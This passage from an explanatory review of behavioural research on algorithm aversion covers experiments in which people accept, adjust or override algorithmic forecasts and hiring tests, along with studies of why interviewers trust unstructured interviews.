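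The researchers also compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals who worked on US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events, including Britain starting the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as human. The professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the online participants were more accurate when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

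The professionals thus lost accuracy by keeping to their own views, although some of the advice was poor. For example, the advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions in response to a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and sanctions were imposed on 29 December. The professionals were also older than the online participants and nearly all men, so expertise may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Because they discounted advice from people as well as from the algorithm, the result is better evidence that professionals trust their own conclusions than that they dislike algorithms.

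### How the two results fit together

Differences in what participants had seen largely explain the apparent contradiction between the two papers. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, nobody learned how the algorithm had performed. In Dietvorst's, participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. People can initially favor an algorithm and turn against it when they see its mistakes.

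The papers also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster, while Logg's could move part of the way towards the advice. A person who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's nearly perfect number has shown more trust in the algorithm than in other people, but is still closer to the original guess. If that person had to choose between the algorithm and the original guess, they might choose either one.

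Which experiment is closer to working life depends on the job. A doctor who uses a warning system finds out about its false alarms. A hiring manager who follows a formula never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so the only mistakes the manager sees are the people it recommended who do badly. Logg and her co-authors note that many forecasts take years to check.

### What hundreds of experiments show

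Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors analysed 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), they proposed that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human. Coders rated each situation on both conditions.

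The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the situations at the median rating on each point. It reports preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. A positive *d* means that people preferred AI. The last column converts *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen person responding to AI is more favourable than one responding to a human, assuming responses are normally distributed. If people had no preference, the chance would be 50%.

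| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | *d* | Chance that the AI response is more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 56% |
| High | High | −0.36 | 40% |
| Low | High | −0.40 | 39% |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | 31% |

People preferred AI only in the first row, as the theory predicts. It is less clear why they disliked it most in the last row, where only one of the conditions fails. Under the researchers' main way of dividing the situations, the figure for that row was −0.47 after they removed eight outliers, much closer to the others. Results also varied widely within each row. In a new study of the kind in the first row, *d* would likely fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some such studies would still find aversion. Because coders supplied the ratings, the analysis can't show what the participants themselves were thinking.

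*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a separate analysis of consumers, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild dislike of AI. The average *d* was −0.21, which corresponds to a 44% chance that the AI response is more favourable. The dislike weakened over two decades of experiments, especially when people were judging competence or performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion in the older literature may come from the artificial way researchers tested it.

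The decline fits a gradual version of the fifth prediction, because AI improved over the same period. But people also became more familiar with AI, and the analysis can't easily separate the two effects. The consumer analysis found the most negative reactions to robots and other AI with a physical form, while MIT Sloan reports that in the other analysis people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body. The analyses may disagree because they included different studies, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful with the finer comparisons in both. A third analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also identified capability as one of the main influences on acceptance.

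### Cadets and the fear of regret

People can rely on an algorithm too much as well as too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

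In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets failed to switch when the advice was correct in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this failure to switch algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The 44.4% and 45.1% also probably include many people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. They are shares of all trials, and the advice was right in only about half of them, so participants kept their first answer in about nine out of ten cases where the advice was correct.

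The cadets also had more reason to trust themselves. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the same as guessing. Cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that their adviser had extensive testing and training as when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on the public's answers. The comparison is also weaker because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common.

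People may also avoid AI because they fear they would regret using it if it failed. In an online experiment, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people to imagine being new at a consulting firm and preparing a market analysis. In the story, colleagues or a manager usually consulted either a senior analyst or an AI tool. Participants then used one of the two, and the client complained about the report. They reported more regret when they had gone against the usual practice, and more when they had used AI than when they had asked the analyst. The extra regret from using AI was smaller when AI was the usual choice. Whether the example came from colleagues or the manager made little difference.

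Participants also blamed the AI tool less than they would have blamed the analyst, so they blamed themselves more. This gives employees a reason to prefer a human adviser even if they expect the AI to be slightly more accurate. Participants only imagined a failure that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show how often fear of regret changes real decisions. But it suggests that new employees would resist a formula less at a firm where everybody already uses it.

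### What a feeling of completion could explain

Sunstein and Gaffe identify five main causes of algorithm aversion. The satisfaction of completing a judgment could explain some of them but not others.

- **Wanting to choose for oneself.** Someone planning a holiday may enjoy the planning, and a retiree may pick investments knowing that an automated adviser would earn more. The satisfaction of reaching a conclusion could be part of what such people would miss. But they may also want responsibility for the result, or want to learn from their own mistakes, and neither requires a feeling that the evidence fits. Sunstein and Gaffe also suggest that some people find decisions stressful and are glad to hand them over. If the account in *Noise* is right, people who get little satisfaction from judging should be the least resistant.
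- **A moral or emotional objection.** Many people dislike the idea of an algorithm deciding who goes to jail before trial or how to treat a critically ill patient. They can feel this without having formed any view of the case, so a sense of completion can't be the cause.
- **A belief that experts have special knowledge.** A cardiologist with twenty years' experience may think that no formula could match it. The feeling of knowing without being able to say why could strengthen this belief, and so could an unwillingness to admit that a formula can replace a hard-won skill. The belief is also sometimes right. Sunstein and Gaffe describe technical support staff who rejected an algorithm's recommendations because they foresaw damage to the company's other systems.
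- **Not knowing why algorithms work.** In one study, people doubted that an algorithm could predict which jokes they would like, even though it did so better than their friends and family. They trusted it more after learning how it worked. The researchers changed people's understanding of the algorithm and did nothing to their satisfaction with their own judgment.
- **Asymmetrical forgiveness.** Dietvorst's experiment with a stranger's forecasts shows that this doesn't depend on having made a judgment oneself.

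The desire to be treated as an individual, which is central to Qin and Lu's theory, also has little to do with reaching a judgment. A patient who wants a human doctor to look at a suspicious mole hasn't diagnosed it and has no conclusion to give up. Many of the 163 studies are about customers, patients, job applicants and readers of computer-written news, who are in the same position. Their reactions matter to a hospital or firm that wants to use an algorithm, but are weak evidence about why the doctor or hiring manager resists one.

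Most participants were students, online workers or other members of the public. Apart from Logg's 70 national security professionals, the closest to working experts were the cadets, who were still in training. People in the main experiments had practised on at most 15 applicants, whereas an admissions officer may have judged thousands and built a reputation on it. Enjoying or overrating one's own judgment could affect professionals more than these experiments suggest. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, which found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting and that those that did made fewer errors, but the survey can't show why the others didn't use algorithms.

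## Forecasters allowed to adjust the algorithm's answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people change an algorithm's answer. Their 2015 experiments had offered only an all-or-nothing choice, and people who had seen the model make mistakes often turned it down. The fourth prediction is that people accept a rule more readily if it leaves them some judgment, so more of them should choose a model they can adjust. The researchers expected the same result for a different reason. They thought people who can't tolerate an algorithm's errors might accept it if they had a chance to catch some.

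In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school seniors on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. A statistical model used the same facts, and everyone learned beforehand that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

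The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they couldn't change. Another could choose the model and adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. A third could choose the model and change its forecasts for 10 of the 20 students by any amount. The last group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked, without having to choose between it and their own.

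In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only 32% of participants chose the model's forecasts about students when they couldn't change them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule the model for ten students, half the total. The groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more because more of them used the model. Participants often changed the forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those with the 10-percentile limit moved them by 4.7 percentiles on average, and according to an earlier draft of the paper, only 39% of those with ten overrides used all ten.

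### How much freedom people need

The second experiment, with 816 online workers, used the same task and varied the size of the limit.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0 |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People chose the model nearly as often when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 hardly matters when the model typically misses by 17.5. The researchers conclude that people want some control over the forecast and care little about how much. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, and nobody tested a limit of 1 percentile or 20. But allowing a small change instead of none clearly made far more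 difference than raising the limit from 2 to 10.

In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 online workers a method for making ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. The workers rated their method, learned how large their errors had been, and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

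People who could adjust were more satisfied with their method, by a little over half a standard deviation as calculated from the paper's test statistics. Those whose adjustments were limited were as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. Confidence that the method had performed well rose by little more than a tenth of a standard deviation, which could be chance. This fits poorly with the account in *Noise* that people mistake the pleasure of judging for a sign of accuracy, because satisfaction and confidence should then rise together. But people rated their satisfaction with the whole method, and they can like a method without feeling that any particular answer fits.

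In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form for the second round, even though they had just seen its errors. Those who had been able to adjust it in the first round were more willing to use it untouched in the second than those who had not (30% compared with 12%). If people enjoyed adjusting the model and wanted to keep doing so, those who had adjusted it should have been less willing to use it untouched. However, the people who had used the untouched model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen errors that might put them off relying on their own judgment.

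The errors in the second round show what each method was worth.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 percentiles |
| Model, untouched | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. People chose these methods themselves, so some of the other differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each method. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

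Combining the second and third experiments gives a rough estimate of what a firm would gain by letting forecasters adjust the model. If 47% of its forecasters accept a model they can't adjust and the rest work alone, the average error is .47 × 18.2 + .53 × 24.5, or 21.5 percentiles. If 70% accept a model they can adjust within a limit, the average error falls to 19.9. If the firm could make everyone use the model unadjusted, it would be 18.2. Letting forecasters adjust the model therefore improves accuracy by bringing in people who would otherwise refuse to use it. If staff can't refuse the model, letting them adjust it has no clear benefit for accuracy, though the researchers warn that people forced to use an imperfect algorithm may become dissatisfied and push for a change.

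### Later tests and other remedies

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different task and found the same effect. The 280 participants used six facts about the time and weather to forecast how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of the participants who could not change its forecasts, 51% chose to use the model, compared with 74% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

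Half the participants also saw graphs of how each of the six facts raised or lowered the model's forecast. The graphs made no detectable difference to how often people chose the model or how accurate their forecasts were. Of those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others. Their average error was 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for the others. People saw the graphs before they chose, and nobody checked how closely they had studied them. The researchers calculate that a study would need about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy this small, so the graphs may help a little.

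Unlike in the test-score experiments, free adjustment did at least as well as limited adjustment, with an average error of 100 bicycles compared with 110. This is probably because everyone with free adjustment saw the model's forecasts, while a quarter of the people offered limited adjustment chose to work without the model. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its forecasts. Some may have spotted real flaws in the model. Others may have been lucky, since someone who stays close to a model for only 20 forecasts can easily finish slightly ahead of it.

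Telling people that an algorithm learns from its mistakes makes them more likely to use it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's assessment of someone's personality, with a possible bonus for picking the accurate one. Among people who knew nothing about the algorithm, 27% chose it. The share was 50% among people who read that it was right 80% of the time, and 66% among people who read that it had improved from 60% to 80% over a year. In another experiment, people could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave the task to a computer. When the researchers called the computer's method an "algorithm", 44% left the task to the computer, and when they called it a "machine learning algorithm", 67% did. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports a similar effect of a "learning" label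 in five studies with 1,167 participants, on financial and healthcare tasks.

A label leaves people no room for judgment, so its success shows that they will accept a rule for reasons the fourth prediction does not cover. Reich and colleagues did not measure whether the label made anyone more accurate, and a seller could put it on a bad algorithm. They also raised the stakes for some participants, who had a one-in-ten chance of receiving a poster of the artwork that an algorithm or a curator picked for them. The higher stakes made no difference. The earlier algebra implies that resistance should weaken as the stakes rise, but a poster is probably too small a prize to test this.

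People's accuracy improved more after seeing a system's answers when its stated confidence matched whether it was right. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right answers were marked as high confidence or wrong ones as low, and by only 2 points where the marks were reversed. People tended to accept wrong answers marked as high confidence and reject right ones marked as low. Everyone saw the marks, so the experiment didn't test whether people use a system more when it displays its confidence.

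A system can also leave some of the judgment to people by giving no advice on some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For some participants, the system gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two, everyone received the same kind of advice, which always pointed to one of the two best options. Among the 30% who rated their financial skill highest, 38% accepted this advice if the system had always advised them, compared with 53% if it had sometimes given no advice. Among the rest, the figures were 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

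The silence therefore helped with the people who were least willing to take advice, and an exploratory analysis suggests that it also made their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people who think they are experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own view. These participants may also have valued the advice more because they had read that the system gave it when it would be useful, although the silences were in fact random. The comparison group, meanwhile, sometimes received advice to swap one good option for another, which could have annoyed them.

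### What adjustments cost

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same test-score task. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between almost identical recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendations unchanged and 73% of the time when they could adjust them. This rise is much smaller than in the American experiments, but participants in those experiments chose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own.

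Adjusting the algorithm's forecasts made them slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. It also raised people's average confidence in the forecasts from 41 to 48 out of 100. Slovic's handicappers also became more confident as they received more facts, but their average accuracy stayed the same.

People also changed the least accurate recommendations less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. This makes sense, because they had the same facts as the algorithm. They couldn't tell from a student's profile that she had done much better than similar students usually do. People need information that the algorithm lacks to find its large errors.

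Suppose a formula forecasts next week's sales of 50 products. For 49 of them, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 units. The other product is about to go on promotion, which will add 100 units that the formula leaves out. A planner who has heard about the promotion guesses that it will add 80. The planner also has hunches about the other 49 products and likes to move each of their forecasts up or down by 5 units.

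If the hunches are unrelated to the formula's errors, each one raises a product's average squared error from 10², or 100, to 10² + 5², or 125. For the promoted product, the squared error is 100² + 10², or 10,100, if the planner leaves the forecast alone, and 20² + 10², or 500, if the planner corrects it. The table gives the average squared error over all 50 products, and its square root as a typical error in units.

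| What the planner does | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 300 | 17.3 |
| Moves all 50 forecasts by 5 on a hunch | 325 | 18.0 |
| Adds 80 to the promoted product only | 108 | 10.4 |
| Adds 80 to that product and moves the rest by 5 | 132.5 | 11.5 |
| Adds 10 to that product, the most a limit allows | 262 | 16.2 |

The 49 small changes make the forecasts worse, and the one large change removes most of the error. The last row shows that a limit like the one in the test-score experiments prevents the useful correction but still permits all the hunches. A limit works well in the laboratory because the participants have no special information, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* warns that it may not improve accuracy when forecasters have such information.

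Small changes can help if the planner has some skill. A change of size *a* in the right direction reduces the squared error by 2*am* − *a*², where *m* is the size of the formula's error, and a change in the wrong direction increases it by 2*am* + *a*². On average, then, the changes pay off only if the share in the right direction is more than

1/2 + *a*/(4*m*),

taking *m* as the formula's average error. That average is about 8 units here, so a planner who moves forecasts by 5 has to get the direction right about 66% of the time. Being slightly better than a coin toss isn't enough.

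### Planners and merchants

In many companies, software already produces a sales forecast that a planner can adjust before the company orders stock. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and two colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

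Planners who raised a forecast improved it much less often than planners who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and his co-authors took this as a sign of optimism. Optimistic adjustments add bias as well as noise because they push many forecasts the same way. The data come from ordinary work, not an experiment, so they can't show how the companies would have done if planners had been allowed to change only a few forecasts. Planners presumably also made their largest adjustments when they knew the most, so a rule telling them to make bigger ones would not help.

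Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where a data-driven tool recommended what to stock and merchants could override it. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. They lowered profits on mature products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little past data.

Grove and Meehl had suspected that a few good overrides might be hidden among many poor ones, and both field studies found such a mixture. The studies also suggest that good overrides occur when the person has new information or the formula has little history to draw on. A company could let staff override freely in those cases and ask for a written reason in others. Staff would still have considerable discretion, but experienced staff may not accept the tool as readily as the students and online workers in the experiments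 did.

### The feeling of judging or the wish for control

The theory in *Noise* offers one explanation of why people like to adjust the model's forecast. Adjusting lets them do the last step of a judgment, matching a number to their impression. Someone who moves the forecast from 62 to 60 may feel that the number now fits. The other explanation is that people want a say in something that affects them, here their bonus, whether or not the number feels right.

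The popularity of the 2-percentile limit seems to support the explanation that people want control. If the model puts a student at the 55th percentile and the forecaster thinks she belongs at the 80th, the forecaster can go only to the 57th, which is unlikely to feel right. But people chose their method before they had seen any students, so they may not have foreseen this. Seeing the model's forecast first may also have made numbers far from it seem less plausible. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely ended up 8 percentiles away from them on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see them.

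Another detail of the first two experiments also suggests that people want control, not only the satisfaction of reaching a judgment. People who chose the unchangeable model still studied every student and entered their own forecasts, which didn't count towards their pay. In both experiments, more than half of those offered the unchangeable model turned it down, even though they could still have had the satisfaction of finishing 20 judgments. This is good evidence for control only if they knew, when they chose, that they would be making forecasts anyway. Letting people choose the algorithm that trains the model, a remedy Bohlen and colleagues list, also gives them control without having them judge cases.

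Neither motive seems specific to machines. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another participant's from 21% to 41%.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary whether people make their own judgment independently of whether they control the forecast. They could do this with four groups and the test-score task.

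| | No say in the final forecast | Some say in it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't judge the student** | Sees only the model's forecast | Sees forecasts from two equally accurate models, without the facts, and picks one |
| **Judges the student** | Studies the facts and enters a forecast, but the model's counts | Studies the facts and adjusts the model's forecast by up to 5 percentiles |

Everyone would know how accurate their method was, so that nobody preferred it in the mistaken belief that it gave better forecasts. After forecasting for ten students, people would rate how finished their answers felt and how much control they had, then choose between keeping the same method and forecasting alone. Compared with the top left group, more people should keep the model in the bottom left group if feeling finished matters, and in the top right group if control matters.

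If people mainly want to finish a judgment, a firm could have its planners write down their own forecasts and then use the model's, with no loss of accuracy. If they want control, the firm has to let them change some of the model's numbers and accept the errors that result.

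## Interviewers who trust the interview

Kahneman once had to return to interviewers some of the control he had given to a formula. In 1955, when he was a young lieutenant in the Israeli army, his superiors asked him to design an interview for recruits entering combat units. Until then, he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers had talked with each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and formed a general impression of how well the recruit would do. The army had found from follow-ups that these impressions were almost useless as predictions.

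Kahneman had just read Meehl's book and followed its advice. He picked six traits that seemed to matter in combat units, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held. Interviewers had to score one trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, so that a good first impression wouldn't raise every score. A formula would combine the six scores, and the interviewers could not change the result.

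The interviewers hated this. One complained, "You are turning us into robots!" Kahneman compromised. They still had to follow his instructions exactly, but could then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and add their own score from 1 to 5.

A few months and several hundred interviews later, Kahneman compared the scores with commanders' evaluations of the soldiers. The sum of the six trait scores predicted performance much better than the old general impressions, though still far from perfectly. He says the interview had gone from "completely useless" to "moderately useful". To his surprise, the closing score did as well as the sum of the six trait scores, and he gave the two equal weight in the final formula. About 45 years later, the army was still telling interviewers to close their eyes.

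Kahneman describes these results without giving correlations. He had changed the questions and the scoring at the same time, so it is hard to know which change helped. The closing score may have added little, because interviewers gave it just after scoring the six traits and probably relied on the same facts. If the trait total and the closing score each correlated .30 with performance and .70 with each other, the formula for adding two tests gives a combined correlation of .60/√(2 + 1.40), or .33. Compared with using the trait total alone, that would put about one more pair of recruits in a hundred in the right order.

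Kahneman has since given similar advice to executives. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he recommended looking at each dimension of a problem separately and delaying intuition until the facts are in. He added that Gary Klein was "violently opposed" to this. Kahneman doubts that chief executives face many problems on which they could have developed intuition like that of Klein's fire commanders.

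He also praised Google for having at least four people assess each candidate independently, which he said cuts the standard deviation of error at least by half. Half is the most that four interviewers can be expected to achieve. If their errors are unrelated, averaging *n* ratings divides the standard deviation of error by √*n*, which is 2 when *n* is 4. Errors that interviewers share, such as a tendency to favor confident talkers, remain in the average.

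### Interviews with random answers

The old army interview was unstructured, meaning that interviewers asked whatever they liked. Many employers still rely on such interviews despite their long record of poor results. In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 applicants it had already rejected, largely because of their interviews. By the end of their first year after medical school, these students had done as well as those the school had chosen first.

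Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked why people keep trusting these interviews. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's earlier grade average and heard that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them also predicted the grades of a second student without an interview, using only the earlier average and background facts such as the student's major and courses.

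The researchers randomly assigned the interviewers to three kinds of interview. In the first, they could ask anything. In the second, they could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the student answered truthfully. The third had the same restriction, but after a break at ten minutes the student secretly began to answer by a rule unrelated to the truth. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you go to parties?" would get a yes because T and P are both in the second half, and "Do you study at night?" would get a no.

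Some of the students giving random answers had worried that the conversation would break down, but it never did. The table shows how well each group's predictions correlated with the real grades, and how strongly interviewers agreed, on a scale of 1 to 4, with two statements about the interview.

| Interview | Accuracy | "I am able to infer a lot about this person" | "I got information that was valuable" |
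|---|---|---|---|
| Any questions | .29 | 2.80 | 3.12 |
| Two-answer questions, true answers | .20 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| Two-answer questions, random after the break | .42 | 2.85 | 3.31 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Interviewers who had spent ten minutes hearing random answers thought they had learned as much as the others did.

Across all three groups, predictions correlated .31 with students' actual grades after an interview and .61 without one. Repeating the earlier grade average would have given .65. For any two students, this means predicting which one would get the higher grade about 60% of the time with an interview, 71% without one, and 73% from the earlier average alone. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, the tendency of irrelevant details to weaken the influence of good evidence. For example, an interviewer who has just met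 a lively, organised student pays less attention to a mediocre record.

They call the other half of the problem sensemaking, meaning that interviewers can fit almost any answer into a story. They describe a woman who got a job partly because the panel admired her calm when she arrived 25 minutes late. She had the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early. Nobody asked her about it, and the panel could as easily have decided she was arrogant.

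In the next experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews in which the answers were either all true or all random. The two groups' ratings were again nearly identical. When the researchers revealed that half of the recordings had random answers and asked which kind each student had seen, 19 of the 32 who had watched random answers thought they were real. This time the interviews did not make predictions worse. They correlated .28 with the real grades after an interview and .26 without one. Interviews did not help in either experiment, and the evidence that they make predictions worse comes mainly from the first, which had only seven grade averages to predict.

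Finally, the researchers described the methods to 169 other students and asked them to rank the kinds of interview by how much they would want each for making accurate predictions. The most common order was an open interview, then true answers to restricted questions, then random answers, then no interview. Random answers ranked above no interview for 96 of the students. Some may have reasoned that it helps to see a person's manner even if the answers are nonsense. These students expected interviews to be informative without having judged anybody, so the satisfaction of reaching a judgment can't explain their preference.

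The interviews with random answers are still some of the best evidence that the signal of judgment completion arises inside the judge. The interviewers formed an impression that they considered informative even though half of what they had heard was meaningless. But the researchers asked the interviewers about information, not about how satisfied or finished they felt.

Working managers can make the same error. As Scientific American reported, Edgar Kausel and his collaborators gave hiring managers pairs of profiles of real airline employees and asked them to pick the better one. All the managers saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and those who also saw interview scores were more overconfident.

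### How much a formula adds in hiring

Selecting applicants professionally is very different from predicting grades as a student. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, collected studies in which experts and a formula used the same evidence to predict how applicants would do at work or in education. The experts usually knew the job and the organisation, and often had more information than the formula. The table gives the average correlations with the outcome. The last column shows the formula's estimated correlation for new applicants.

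| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Promotion | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The figures for job performance, .28 for judgment and .44 for the formula, correspond to the 59% and 65% of correctly ordered pairs that Kahneman and colleagues presented to executives. With the more cautious figure of .40 for new applicants, the formula orders 63% of pairs correctly. In the earlier algebra, an executive would then refuse the formula whenever the satisfaction of judging was worth more than .04*V*, instead of .06*V*. For promotion, the formula has no advantage with new applicants.

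This widely quoted difference comes from only nine samples. In five of them, though, the formula was a plain sum or average of the scores, with no calculated weights that could fit the sample too well, and it beat the experts every time, by .07 to .12. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at gathering information about applicants and worse at combining it. The same was true of the army interview, where the interviewers' scores became useful once a formula added them up.

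### Managers who hired against a test

The studies behind these averages compared predictions on paper, but *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined what happened when 15 firms gave their managers a hiring test and let them ignore it. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for low.

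The firms' main difficulty was keeping staff. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks of that were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Managers often overrode the test. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the rate is one third. The average rate across the firms was 22%.

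An exception could be a broken leg, a case where the manager knows something the test missed. To tell good reasons from bad, the researchers wrote a manager's payoff from a hire as

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager to the applicant, and *k* is how much that attraction counts. A manager whose *k* is zero makes an exception only on learning something good about the applicant, so managers like this who make more exceptions should end up with better workers. If managers who make more exceptions get worse workers, many of the exceptions must come from *b*.

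Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than others' at the same location hired worse workers, who stayed about 6% less time. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. After the firm introduced it, workers stayed about 26% longer at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer at one with a rate one standard deviation above average.

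Exceptions had no clear link to output per hour where the firms recorded it, so managers weren't accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers either. Some passed-over applicants got jobs at the same place a month or more later. Among these, greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, while greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance.

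The researchers did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and they couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when they kept only the cases with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn that managers' private knowledge may be worth more in skilled work, or where managers supervise the people they hire, which these managers generally did not.

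The data can't show why managers made exceptions. The *b* in the formula could be a preference for people like themselves, an honest mistake about who will stay, or the pleasure of finding a candidate who feels right. Each would produce the same shorter stays.

### Why interviewers keep their discretion

The psychologist Scott Highhouse, in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (2008), reports a survey of 206 personnel professionals. By more than three to one, they agreed that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates, but also that an informal talk reveals more and that they could "read between the lines" to spot whom to hire. Ignorance of the research therefore can't fully explain their trust in interviews. In another study, retail managers gave more weight to any trait, even intelligence, when told it had been assessed by an interviewer rather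 than by a test.

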